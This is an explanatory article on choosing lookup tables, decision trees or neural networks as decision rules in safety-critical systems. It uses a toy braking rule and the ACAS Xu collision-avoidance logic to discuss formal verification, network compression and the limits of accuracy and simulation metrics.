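# Choosing lookup tables, decision trees or other checkable models over neural networks in safety-critical systems

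## Lookup tables, decision trees and neural networks as decision rules

A safety-critical system, such as an airliner's collision warning, a train's brakes or an insulin pump, is one whose failure can kill people. Many of these systems contain a decision rule, which is software that takes a few measurements and returns an action. Engineers can store the same rule in several forms. A lookup table lists an output for each cell of a grid laid over the inputs. A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees or takes a vote among them. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

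Lookup tables, decision trees and neural networks differ in how much memory they need, how closely they reproduce the intended rule, whether a person can read them, and how hard it is to prove anything about them, which matters in aviation. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe how the software standard DO-178C allowed certification to use formal methods, which apply logic and mathematics to establish facts about every possible run of a program. A formal method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. A method that is both sound and complete gives exact verification, meaning that for a stated region of inputs, it either proves the property for every input or returns an input that breaks it.

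Researchers have tried nearly all of these forms on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its tables have hundreds of millions of entries, so a toy example is a better place to start.

### A braking rule in four forms

For example, a vehicle's decision rule might take the measured distance to the obstacle ahead (0 to 80 m) and the vehicle's speed (0 to 40 m/s), and return either "brake" or "carry on". The property to prove, "if near and fast, brake", is that the output is "brake" whenever the obstacle is nearer than 40 m and the speed is above 20 m/s. This is a single-decision property, meaning that it concerns the output of one run of the rule.

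A table for this rule might use four distances and four speeds. Each entry below is a score, positive where braking is the better action.

| Distance | 5 m/s | 15 m/s | 25 m/s | 35 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 m | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 50 m | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| 70 m | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 |

The software finds the grid point nearest to the measured values and reads its score. Each score therefore applies to every input in a cell measuring 20 m by 10 m/s. At 37 m and 22 m/s, for example, the nearest point is 30 m and 25 m/s, which has a score of 1, so the vehicle brakes. The near-and-fast region consists of four cells, with scores 3, 5, 1 and 3. All are positive, so checking these four scores is enough to show that the vehicle brakes for every input in the region.

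The check has to cover every cell that the region touches, including cells whose grid point lies outside it. If "near" had meant nearer than 45 m, for example, the region would overlap the cells around 50 m, and the cell at 50 m and 25 m/s holds −1. An obstacle at 42 m, met at 25 m/s, would then break the property, even though every grid point inside the region still has a positive score.

A decision tree stores thresholds and outputs:

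- If the speed is above 18 m/s, brake when the distance is below 45 m and otherwise carry on.
- If the speed is 18 m/s or less, brake when the distance is below 10 m and otherwise carry on.

Each leaf of such a tree corresponds to a box of inputs, because every test on the path to it compares one input with one number. Checking the property means intersecting each box with the near-and-fast region. The two low-speed leaves don't overlap the region, since they require 18 m/s or less. Neither does the fast-and-far leaf, which starts at 45 m. Only the leaf for fast and below 45 m overlaps it, and that leaf's output is "brake", so the property holds. If the distance threshold were 35 m, the fast-and-far leaf would overlap the region between 35 and 40 m, and any point in the overlap would be a counterexample.

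Now take a sum of three small trees, with the vehicle braking when the total is positive:

- Tree 1 gives 3 when the distance is below 30 m, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives 1 when the speed is above 15 m/s, and −5 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives −1 when the distance is below 25 m, 1 from 25 m up to 50 m, and −3 from 50 m on.

A single leaf no longer determines the answer, so the check has to consider all 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations of one leaf from each tree. Inside the near-and-fast region, Tree 2 always gives 1 and Tree 3 never reaches its last leaf, which leaves four combinations, with totals of 3, 5, 1 and −1. The combination that totals −1 is impossible because it requires an obstacle to be both "30 m or more" away in Tree 1 and "below 25 m" away in Tree 3. The other three totals are positive, so the property holds. A cruder method that added up each tree's worst output would have raised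 a false alarm.

The network version has two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn anything else into zero. One unit computes D = max(0, distance − 20) and the other computes V = max(0, speed − 10). The output is 2V − D + 5, and the system again brakes when it is positive. The max makes a network awkward to reason about, but each unit is either on or off, and for any fixed on/off pattern the whole network is a linear formula. Two units give four such patterns.

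| D unit | V unit | Output | Near and fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 5 | impossible, speed is at most 10 |
| on | off | 25 − distance | impossible, speed is at most 10 |
| off | on | 2 × speed − 15 | possible, output above 25 |
| on | on | 2 × speed − distance + 5 | possible, output above 5 |

A linear formula takes its lowest value over a rectangle at a corner, which for the last row is 40 m and 20 m/s. The output there is 5, so the property holds. Urban and Miné caution that such proofs usually assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Rounding is not a concern with a margin of 5, but it could be with a margin of a millionth. It hardly affects the table and the single tree, because at run time they compare stored numbers and do no addition.

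All four checks cut the inputs into pieces on which the model is simple, then go through the pieces. The number of pieces depends on the model. A tree has one piece per leaf, and Urban and Miné report that formal methods researchers at first ignored single trees as too easy to be interesting. Urban and Miné do not extend that judgement to ensembles, where the combinations of leaves multiply. The networks that researchers use most often for ACAS Xu have six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each, so their 300 units have 2^300 (about 10^90) conceivable on/off patterns. Practical tools avoid listing them all. Reluplex, a solver built for such networks, splits a unit into its two cases only when it has had to repair that unit's value too often, though the worst case is still exponential in the number of units.

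### Four ideas that people run together

People often call a model "transparent" or "trustworthy" to mean that it is exactly verifiable, that it is interpretable, that somebody has explained it afterwards, or that it has passed its tests. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

A model is exactly verifiable for a given property if some procedure can determine, in reasonable time, whether the model satisfies it. The two-unit network is exactly verifiable for the braking property, and so is a table with ninety million entries, even though it is too large for a person to read. The guarantee covers only the property checked. If that property doesn't specify what the rule should do when the distance sensor reports zero, the proof above doesn't cover that case.

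An interpretable model is one whose steps a person can follow. The four-leaf tree qualifies, and the two-unit network probably does too, for a reader willing to do a little arithmetic. Models quickly lose this property as they grow. A tree with a hundred thousand leaves can be checked leaf by leaf like the small one, given some computer time, but a person can follow only one path at a time and would struggle to say what the whole tree does. A readable program isn't always possible to prove correct, either. As Urban and Miné recall, a theorem of Rice implies that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct, and a ten-line program with a loop can be clear on every line and still be beyond any automatic prover.

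Explaining a model afterwards means fitting a simpler model to it and reading the simpler one. Suppose an engineer offers the four-leaf tree as an explanation of the two-unit network. At 46 m and 30 m/s the tree's output is "carry on", but the network's output is 2 × 30 − 46 + 5 = 19, so the vehicle brakes. Anyone who had learned the rule from the tree would be wrong about the vehicle, and a proof about the tree would not apply to the network unless somebody also proved that the two agree throughout the region. Distillation, which trains a simpler model to imitate a more complex one, can use the same fitting step. If the engineer then installs the tree in the vehicle instead of the network, the tree makes the decisions, and proofs about the tree apply to them.

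Testing a model on a sample of inputs can miss errors. If a typing error changed the tree's 45 m threshold to 39.9 m, the fast-and-far leaf would wrongly cover one part in 400 of the near-and-fast region. A test of 100 random near-and-fast cases would have about a 78 per cent chance of missing this, while the leaf-by-leaf check would find it at once. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point for aviation that no finite test set can certify a model across a complete and possibly large input space. The exception is a finite input space, where testing the model on every input it can receive is also a proof, and much of the case for tables rests on this.

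### The running case: ACAS Xu

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a redesign of the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger aircraft must carry. The US Federal Aviation Administration led the development of both. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns, and it flew successfully on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014. The running example is the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu, which issues the turn advisories.

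The logic uses seven state variables to choose among five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. In the list below, the ownship is the aircraft that carries the system and the intruder is the other one. The grid counts come from *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

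| Variable | Meaning | Grid values |
|---|---|---|
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 10 |
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 41 |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | 39 |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | 39 |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 12 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 12 |
| a_prev | the previous advisory | 5, one table for each |

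One table therefore covers 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states, and the five tables together cover about 449 million. Each state has a score for each of the five advisories. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) used an earlier, smaller version with 120 million grid points over all seven variables, already thinned to be 180 times smaller than the original computation. Even the thinned version takes over two gigabytes, more than certified avionics can easily hold, which motivated the search for a replacement.

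Nobody wrote these scores by hand. The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a cost for each step. In the account that *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* gives of the airliner version, a near mid-air collision carries a large penalty and issuing an advisory a small one, so the system prefers to stay quiet unless silence is dangerous. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Dynamic programming then computes, for every state s and action a, the expected total cost of taking a now and acting as well as possible from then on. In the standard textbook form this is

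Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the minimum over the next actions a′. The computation starts from rough values and repeats this update, or works backwards from the moment of closest approach, until every entry is consistent with its successors. All of this happens on the ground. In flight the software only looks up entries and compares them. Boniol and colleagues describe the entries as costs, with the lowest one winning, and Julian and colleagues describe them as scores, with the highest one winning; the difference is only a sign.

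A decision tree or neural network that replaces the table also outputs five scores. In the trees that Julian and colleagues tried, each leaf holds the average scores of all the table entries that fall into it. Their first network takes the seven variables and returns the five scores in a single pass. The later and better-known design uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of a previous advisory and a band of τ, so each network has only five inputs.

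### What a visit to every cell settles

The state that the sensors report will almost never fall exactly on a grid point. For ACAS Xu, both Boniol and colleagues and Julian and colleagues describe the simplest remedy, which is to use the nearest grid point. The argument from the braking table then applies unchanged. For example, the property "if the intruder is close and ahead, do not report clear of conflict" covers a region that touches at most 449 million cells. The scores are constant inside each cell, so the winning advisory is constant too. Checking all of these cells therefore either proves the property or finds a cell that violates it.

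Boniol and colleagues call verification directly on the tables computationally prohibitive, which seems too strong for a single property of this kind. They measured an average of 123 microseconds for a random lookup on a desktop computer. At that rate, visiting all 449 million states takes a little over 15 hours, and a program that read the entries in storage order should take far less. Their own method, which stores the winning advisories as a decision diagram, is more convenient for checking many properties. It works on the grid states themselves, so the problem with the 45 m boundary applies here too. Where the edge of a property runs between two grid points, the conditions have to include the cells that the edge cuts through.

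Checking every cell of a lookup table does not show what happens over time. The braking table provably brakes at 39 m and 40 m/s, but a vehicle that slows by 8 m/s each second needs 100 m to stop from that speed, so it hits the obstacle with its brakes fully on. Never hitting anything is a closed-loop property, because each decision changes the next input, and proving it requires a model of the vehicle as well as of the rule. The same problem arises in aircraft collision avoidance. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, point out that two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude can be so close that no flyable advisory saves them. For the airliner version, they first use equations of motion to prove in which situations a given advisory is safe if the pilot follows it, assuming that the intruder flies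 straight at constant speed and the pilot reacts within five seconds. A program then compares the table's advisory at each grid point with those safe situations.

### Interpolating between grid points

Jeannin and colleagues describe how ACAS Xa, the airliner version, blends the scores of all the surrounding grid points instead of using only the nearest one. Each score is weighted by how close its point is, a method called multilinear interpolation. The advisories then change less abruptly as the aircraft move, but the cell-by-cell proof no longer works.

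The braking table shows why. A distance of 39 m and a speed of 21 m/s fall between grid points at 30 m and 50 m, and at 15 m/s and 25 m/s. The distance is 45 per cent of the way from 30 to 50, and the speed is 60 per cent of the way from 15 to 25. Blending over speed gives scores of 0.2 at 30 m and −1.8 at 50 m, and blending those over distance gives −0.7. The vehicle therefore carries on, although it is near and fast. All four grid points inside the near-and-fast region have positive scores, but near the region's edge the blend also uses points outside it.

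An exact check is still possible but takes more work. Between neighbouring grid points, the blended score is linear in each input when the others are held fixed, so its lowest value over a rectangle is at a corner. The check therefore divides the near-and-fast region along the grid values and evaluates the score at the corners of every piece. It finds the failure at 40 m and 20 m/s, where the score is −1. Each piece has four corners with two inputs, but would have 64 with the six numerical inputs of an ACAS Xu table.

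Checking the corners of each piece is enough for a property that requires a particular action, but not for one that forbids an action. For example, with an intruder dead ahead, turning left might score 10, "clear of conflict" 6 and turning right 0 at one grid point, with the scores for left and right swapped at a neighbouring point. "Clear of conflict" is chosen at neither point, but halfway between them left and right both average 5, so it wins with 6. To rule this out, a checker has to search the inside of each piece for a state where "clear of conflict" beats all the alternatives at the same time, which means solving a set of inequalities for every piece.

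The same problem affects ACAS Xu, even though it looks up the nearest point. Because the sensors are noisy, according to Julian and colleagues, a filter supplies several possible states with weights. The software looks up the scores for each state, multiplies them by the weights, adds them up and chooses the advisory with the best total. This blends cells just as interpolation does. If one advisory has the best score in every cell involved, it also has the best total, provided that no weight is negative. But "clear" can have the best total even if it wins in none of the cells, as in the example with the intruder dead ahead. A cell-by-cell proof therefore covers the table's answer for a single, exactly known state, but not always the advisory the aircraft acts on. With several intruders, the system also combines the scores for each intruder before it chooses. The tables store scores, and not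 just winning advisories, because the system needs them for these sums.

The sources disagree on whether ACAS Xu interpolates scores between the grid points of its tables. Christensen and colleagues write that the original table-based implementations do, including ACAS Xu's horizontal logic. But one of the two works they cite for this, the paper by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, describes a nearest-neighbour lookup. Boniol and colleagues, working with the later and larger tables, describe the same. Nearest-neighbour lookup is the better-supported account for ACAS Xu, while the airliner version uses interpolation.

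A network that replaces the table accepts the raw measurements and computes an answer for any state directly. Plots by Julian, Lopez and colleagues in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* show regions of equal advisory that look choppy for the table and smooth for the network. But the table does not directly specify what the network should answer between grid points, so checking the network against it requires a definition of agreement there. Christensen and colleagues compare their networks with the table at every grid point, and at run time they move each measured state to the closest grid point before giving it to the network, so the finite check covers every input the network will ever receive. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, took the harder approach of checking the continuous input space.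 They cut it into boxes along the grid values and used verification tools to show, for each box, that the network can only give advisories that the table gives for that box. They did this for a single value of τ and one fixed pair of speeds, which still left 304,000 boxes to prove.

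## What compressing a table into a neural network gains

Julian and colleagues (2018) compressed the ACAS Xu table into a neural network, cutting its memory by a factor of about 1,000. They also reported that the network was safer than the table, but the difference is within the noise of their simulations. The network changes some of the table's decisions, more often where the table calls for a turn.

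### Getting below 120 MB

Dynamic programming produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores for the horizontal logic. The designers cut them to about 2.4 GB by dropping grid points where neighbouring scores varied smoothly. A modern computer could hold that, but certifying new avionics hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted a version that would fit on the computers aircraft already carry. They judged that anything under 120 MB would be small enough, though no formal limit exists.

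Ordinary file compression doesn't help, because the software would have to unpack the whole table into memory before using it. In the 2016 precursor to the study, Julian and colleagues instead tried folding the table, which they called origami compression. They split it into 25 smaller tables, one for each pair of previous and next advisory, and stored only one copy of tables that were nearly identical or nearly mirror images of each other. The most cautious setting reduced the table to 813 MB and changed the best advisory in 0.34 per cent of states. The most aggressive reduced it to 173 MB, still above the target, and changed the best advisory in 11.61 per cent.

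The 2018 study tested a single decision tree over all seven variables. Training repeatedly splits the table entries at the threshold that makes the scores within each side as similar as possible. The policy error, the share of the table's states in which a model gives a different advisory than the table does, was above 6 per cent for trees of up to 100 MB and 2.02 per cent for a 2.4 MB neural network. Only the largest trees tested, above 100 MB, had a lower error than the network.

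### A loss that protects the best advisory

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the targets. The usual loss, mean squared error, causes trouble here because the two best scores are close together in many states. Suppose the table gives a weak left turn −2.0 and "clear of conflict" −2.1. A network that outputs −2.1 and −2.0 has a tiny squared error but picks the wrong advisory, while one that outputs −1.7 and −2.4 has errors three times as large but picks the right one. Training the network to predict only the best advisory would avoid this, but the system also needs the scores because it adds them up over several possible states and several intruders.

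Julian and colleagues kept the squared error and made it asymmetric. In symbols, the loss for one state is

Σ w(a) × (network's score for a − table's score for a)²,

where the sum runs over the five advisories a. The weight w(a) is 1 when the error is harmless, some larger factor c when the network scores a losing advisory too high, and 4c when it scores the best advisory too low. The 4 makes up for there being four losing advisories for every best one. In the example, the first network's loss is 0.05c and the second's is 0.18, so training prefers the second whenever c is above 3.6. With this loss the network kept 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turn advisories, against 72 to 74 per cent with the ordinary squared error.

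That difference also affects the comparison with trees, because their splitting rule was based only on how similar the scores were and did nothing to keep the best advisory ranked first. A tree built with a similar asymmetric loss might have done better than 6 per cent, but it would also have had to make up a fortyfold difference in memory.

The asymmetric loss does little to keep the other advisories in order. In the 2016 study the network changed the best advisory in 2.07 per cent of states, but it changed the order of the best two in 23.83 per cent. This doesn't matter when the aircraft's state is known exactly. But when the software adds weighted scores over several possible states, a second-best advisory can have the best total, so the 2.07 per cent figure may understate how often the network's advice would differ from the table's in flight.

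### From one network to forty-five

The first network had six hidden layers and about 600,000 weights, and took four days to train on four graphics processors. It was 50 times slower than a table lookup. ACAS Xu issues an advisory every second and may have to handle 30 intruders, each with several possible states, so old hardware would have to evaluate the network hundreds of times per second. The researchers first tried pruning, which deletes the connections with the smallest weights. Removing 60 per cent of the connections doubled the policy error, and the speed-up would still have been far too small.

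They then split the table by previous advisory and by τ, and trained a separate network on each of the 45 parts. Each network had six layers of 45 units, or about 11,000 weights. The total memory stayed about the same, but the run time fell to 0.97 times the table's because only one small network runs for each state. This ratio depends on the machine and the table. On a desktop computer, Boniol and colleagues measured an average of 1.6 microseconds for a network and 123 microseconds for a lookup in their larger tables.

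In the simulations, the first array of small networks was less safe than the lookup table. The table below gives the results of both rounds. A reversal is a change in the direction of the advised turn, and a split alert is one that the system interrupts with "clear of conflict" before the threat is over. Julian and colleagues modified the lookup table between the two rounds to reduce split alerts, so the first two rows are not comparable with the other four.

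| Decision rule | Simulated encounters | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 | Alerts | Reversals | Split alerts | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.5 million | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% | not measured | 1 |
| Single large network | 1.5 million | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% | not measured | 50 |
| Updated table | 10 million | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% | 1 |
| First array of 45 networks | 10 million | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% | 0.97 |
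| Array trained without the penalty | 10 million | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% | 0.97 |
| Array also trained with online costs | 10 million | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% | 0.97 |

One cause was a sudden step in the scores. If the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight on, the table lowers the score for "clear of conflict" so that the system doesn't end the alert too early. This penalty applies inside a sharp-edged band of states. Far from the intruder, the score is about 0 outside the band and −15 or lower inside it. A network computes a continuous function, so it uses much of its capacity to approximate the step and becomes less accurate elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had the software calculate it afterwards from the aircraft's positions and speeds.

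The other cause was the asymmetric loss. In flight, the system adjusts the scores by adding "online costs". After a strong turn, for example, it lowers the scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak turns. The loss had widened the gap between the best advisory and the runner-up, so an adjustment that changed the table's decision often left the network's unchanged. The researchers fixed this by adding the online costs before determining which advisory the loss should treat as best.

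### Whether the last network is safer than the table

If every encounter counts equally, the table's rate of 1.472 per 10,000 gives 1,472 near mid-air collisions over 10 million encounters, and the network's rate of 1.451 gives 1,451. Counts of rare events vary by chance by roughly their square root, about 38 here, and the difference between two independent counts varies by about 54. The observed difference is 21, so the simulations don't show which system is safer. The network could plausibly have anywhere from 9 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions than the table to 6 per cent more. Confirming a difference of this size would take about 260 million encounters.

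The two systems were presumably tested on the same 10 million encounters, so the comparison depends only on those that ended differently. A difference of 21 would be convincing if there were fewer than about 115 of these. That seems unlikely, since the alert rates imply that the systems disagreed about whether to alert in at least 190,000 encounters. In the 2016 study, each encounter was also weighted by its likelihood, and the set concentrated on near misses. If the 2018 simulations worked the same way, 1,472 is only a rough guide to the number of collisions behind the rate.

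By the same arithmetic, the first array's 374 extra collisions are more than six times the chance variation, so it really was worse. The array trained without the penalty had 92 extra, which could be chance. In the earlier round, the single network's apparent advantage, about 191 collisions against 232, is borderline. In their conclusion, Julian and colleagues claim only that the compressed versions perform as well as the table. The evidence supports this better than it supports the claim in their abstract that the network improves safety.

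### Comparing the networks with the tables state by state

In 2026, Boniol and colleagues compared the outputs of five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, with the table's advisory at every state. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99 per cent of the states where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of the states where the advisory is to turn. The researchers conclude that networks are systematically weak where correct behaviour matters most for safety.

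But the networks almost certainly learned from different tables than those in the 2026 test. The 2018 table had 120 million states, or about 2.7 million for each of the 45 networks, while the tested tables have about 9 million for each previous advisory and value of τ. The tested tables also have ten values of τ, while the networks cover nine, according to Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Boniol and colleagues cite an industry standard from December 2020 for their tables' grid, but *Reluplex* (2017) had already described an array of 45 networks replacing the 2 GB table. The tested networks may also differ slightly from those in the 2018 study, because they have 50 units per layer rather than 45.

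It is also unclear whether Boniol and colleagues compared each network only at the values of τ it covers. They chose the first network for each table, which is the one for τ = 0 in Bak and Tran's numbering. Running that network on the whole table would add errors unrelated to compression.

The 57 to 70 per cent therefore measures how well these public networks substitute for the newer tables, not how much accuracy compression loses. It still matters to anyone who wants to treat a proof about the public networks as a proof about ACAS Xu.

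The better evidence on what compression loses comes from comparing networks with the tables they were trained on. In the 2018 study, the single network agreed with its table in 98 per cent of states. Christensen and colleagues report 99.65 per cent for a simplified horizontal system and 97.77 per cent for a simplified vertical one, and they quote 95.4 and 95.8 per cent for the networks of Damour and colleagues. The highest figure comes from a much easier task. The simplified horizontal system fixes the speeds of both aircraft, so its networks had about 2.5 states to learn for each weight, compared with 200 in the 2018 study. They also learned only which advisory the table selects, not the scores.

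These figures are all averages over every state. Only the 2018 study also reports agreement for turns, and it shows a milder form of the same weakness. The network disagreed with the table in 2 per cent of all states but in 6 to 10 per cent of the states where the table advises a turn.

### Why both measures can look good when decisions are wrong

An average over states mostly reflects the easy ones. The worst network in the 2026 test matched 57 per cent of the turns and 98 per cent of the clear states. If 10 per cent of a table's states called for a turn and the rest were clear, that network would still agree with the table in almost 94 per cent of states. The average also counts every state equally, regardless of how likely an aircraft is to be in it or how dangerous the wrong advisory would be.

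Errors tend to gather at the boundaries between regions with different advisories. Where the scores change gradually, the two best advisories are almost tied at these boundaries, so choosing the wrong one lowers the table's score very little, and a 6 per cent error on turns could be nearly harmless. Where the scores jump, as at the edge of the penalty band, the same mistake could lower the score much more. Measuring how much the table's score drops when the network's choice replaces the table's best advisory would be more informative than an agreement rate, in which a drop of 0.01 and a drop of 15 count the same.

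Collision rates can also stay almost the same when many decisions change. The most aggressive origami table picked a different advisory from the original in 11.61 per cent of states, yet it had 1.554 collisions per 10,000 encounters against the original's 1.546. It also alerted and reversed its advice more often. The collision rate probably barely changed in part because the system decides again every second, so a later advisory can make up for a bad one. The rate is also a net figure. If the compressed version prevents 200 collisions that the table would have allowed and causes 200 that the table would have prevented, the rate stays the same. Julian and colleagues show two encounters in which the network avoids a collision and the table does not, but they don't report how many had the opposite result.

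Bak and Tran searched backwards from collision states and found that the public networks cause collisions even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. In one case the ownship is already moving out of the path of an intruder coming up from behind, and the network turns it back into that path. Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. Under the same assumptions, Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters. A batch averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters, when they were closing vertically. In 150 million of these vertical encounters, no ownship in a collision flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

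Bak and Tran searched only the networks, so these collisions could come from the compression or from the table itself. Finding out would require running the same encounters with the table the networks were trained on.

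## What it costs to prove properties of the compressed network

The 45 networks that replace the ACAS Xu table take up less than 3 MB, but they accept any real-valued input, so a proof can't check them cell by cell and has to work on each network's formula instead. Checks of single-decision properties that took ten days of computing in 2017 now take a few hours at most. Closed-loop properties still take a lot of computation to prove, and the first attempt to cover the full range of aircraft speeds found collisions instead of a proof.

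### Why the worst case is hard

The obvious exact method is to check the linear formula for every on/off pattern, of which n units can have up to 2^n. *Reluplex* includes a proof that the problem itself is hard. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. Most computer scientists expect that none exists.

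The proof turns a logic puzzle, called 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, one unit helps to compute

1 − max(0, 1 − (x + y + (1 − z))),

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses. With 20 clauses, the property "the output is always below 20" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve every such puzzle fast. (A few extra units, and a threshold slightly below 20, deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

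The networks in this proof have as many inputs as the puzzle has variables. An ACAS Xu network has only five, which greatly limits the number of possible patterns. As long as the pattern in the earlier layers stays fixed, each unit in the next layer switches along a flat plane, and 50 planes cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million pieces. Six layers of 50 units then allow at most about 10^38 patterns, compared with the 10^90 conceivable ones. That is still far too many to list, but a property usually concerns a small region, in which most units never switch. An image classifier has thousands of inputs, so 50 planes can produce all 2^50 combinations and the number of patterns isn't reduced in this way.

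### Splitting units and splitting inputs

Solvers compute bounds first to avoid listing patterns. Suppose a small network for the braking vehicle has two units, A = max(0, distance − 10) and B = max(0, distance − 20), and its output is A − B. The property requires an output above −1 for every distance from 0 to 40 m. The true lowest output is 0, so the property holds.

The crudest bound treats the units separately. A is at least 0 and B is at most 20, so the output is at least −20, which is too low to prove the property. A better bound replaces B's bent graph with a triangle around it. The triangle's upper edge is the straight line from B's value at 0 m to its value at 40 m, so B is at most half the distance. This raises the lower bound to −5, reached at 10 m, which is still too low. The solver therefore splits on unit B, treating distances below and above 20 m as separate cases. Below 20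 m, B is off and the output is just A, which is never negative. Above 20 m, both units are on and the output is exactly 10. These two cases are enough, because A is always on when B is on and so needs no split of its own above 20 m.

*Extending Neural Network Verification* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) describes an exact and an approximate method for whole layers. The exact method passes the set of possible inputs through the network and splits it in two at every unit that could be either on or off, so the number of sets can double with each such unit. The approximate method uses the triangle relaxation and keeps a single set, which scales much better but can raise false alarms. Practical solvers combine the two, using the approximate bounds where they are good enough and splitting elsewhere.

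The solver Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each unit by two variables, the value before the max and the value after it, and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent. It repairs one mismatch at a time and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Its developers often found that splitting about 10 per cent of the units tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others.

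A solver can also split the inputs. It halves the range of one input, computes bounds for each half, and halves again wherever the bounds are still too loose. Halving each of five inputs four times gives about a million boxes, which a graphics processor can work through in large batches. Halving each of 3,072 pixel values even once would give 2^3,072 boxes, far too many to check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a tool, PyRAT, that can split inputs on small problems and splits units on larger ReLU networks.

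How hard a network is to verify also depends on how its function is written down. One benchmark in the competition consists of existing networks, including some from ACAS Xu, rewritten to have more undecided units while computing the same function. The rewritten networks are harder to verify.

### The ten properties of 2017

The 2017 study first tried general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. Two of the solvers answered none, two answered two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each. The study then checked ten properties of the kind an engineer might write down. The times below are totals for all the networks on which the solver finished.

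| Property | Situation and requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | all 45 | holds for 41, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36, those with a turn as previous advisory | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and oncoming: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 8 |
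| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | holds | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | fails | 11 |
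| 9 | Intruder near, previous weak right: strong left | 1 | holds | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 6 |

The solved cases took about 244 hours in total. Much of the variation in solving time comes from the size of the region being checked. Property 3, which covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a narrow range of directions, took 11 minutes per network on average. The solver never finished Property 7, which covers every distance, direction and speed the network accepts. A smaller experiment showed the same pattern when it tested whether the advisory at a given point stays the same if every input moves by up to some tolerance. For one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds with a tolerance of 0.01 and four hours with a tolerance of 0.1.

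After property 2 failed, the researchers decided that the networks were behaving acceptably because they tend to repeat the previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may continue to do so even for a distant intruder. This meant the property was wrong, or at least too strict. Property 8 failed because the solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

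### The same benchmark in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Its ACAS Xu benchmark tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. Each check is limited to 116 seconds so that the whole set fits into six hours. Ladner and colleagues report that three of the thirteen tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) solved all 186 within the limit, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The 186 checks include all five cases on which Reluplex had timed out.

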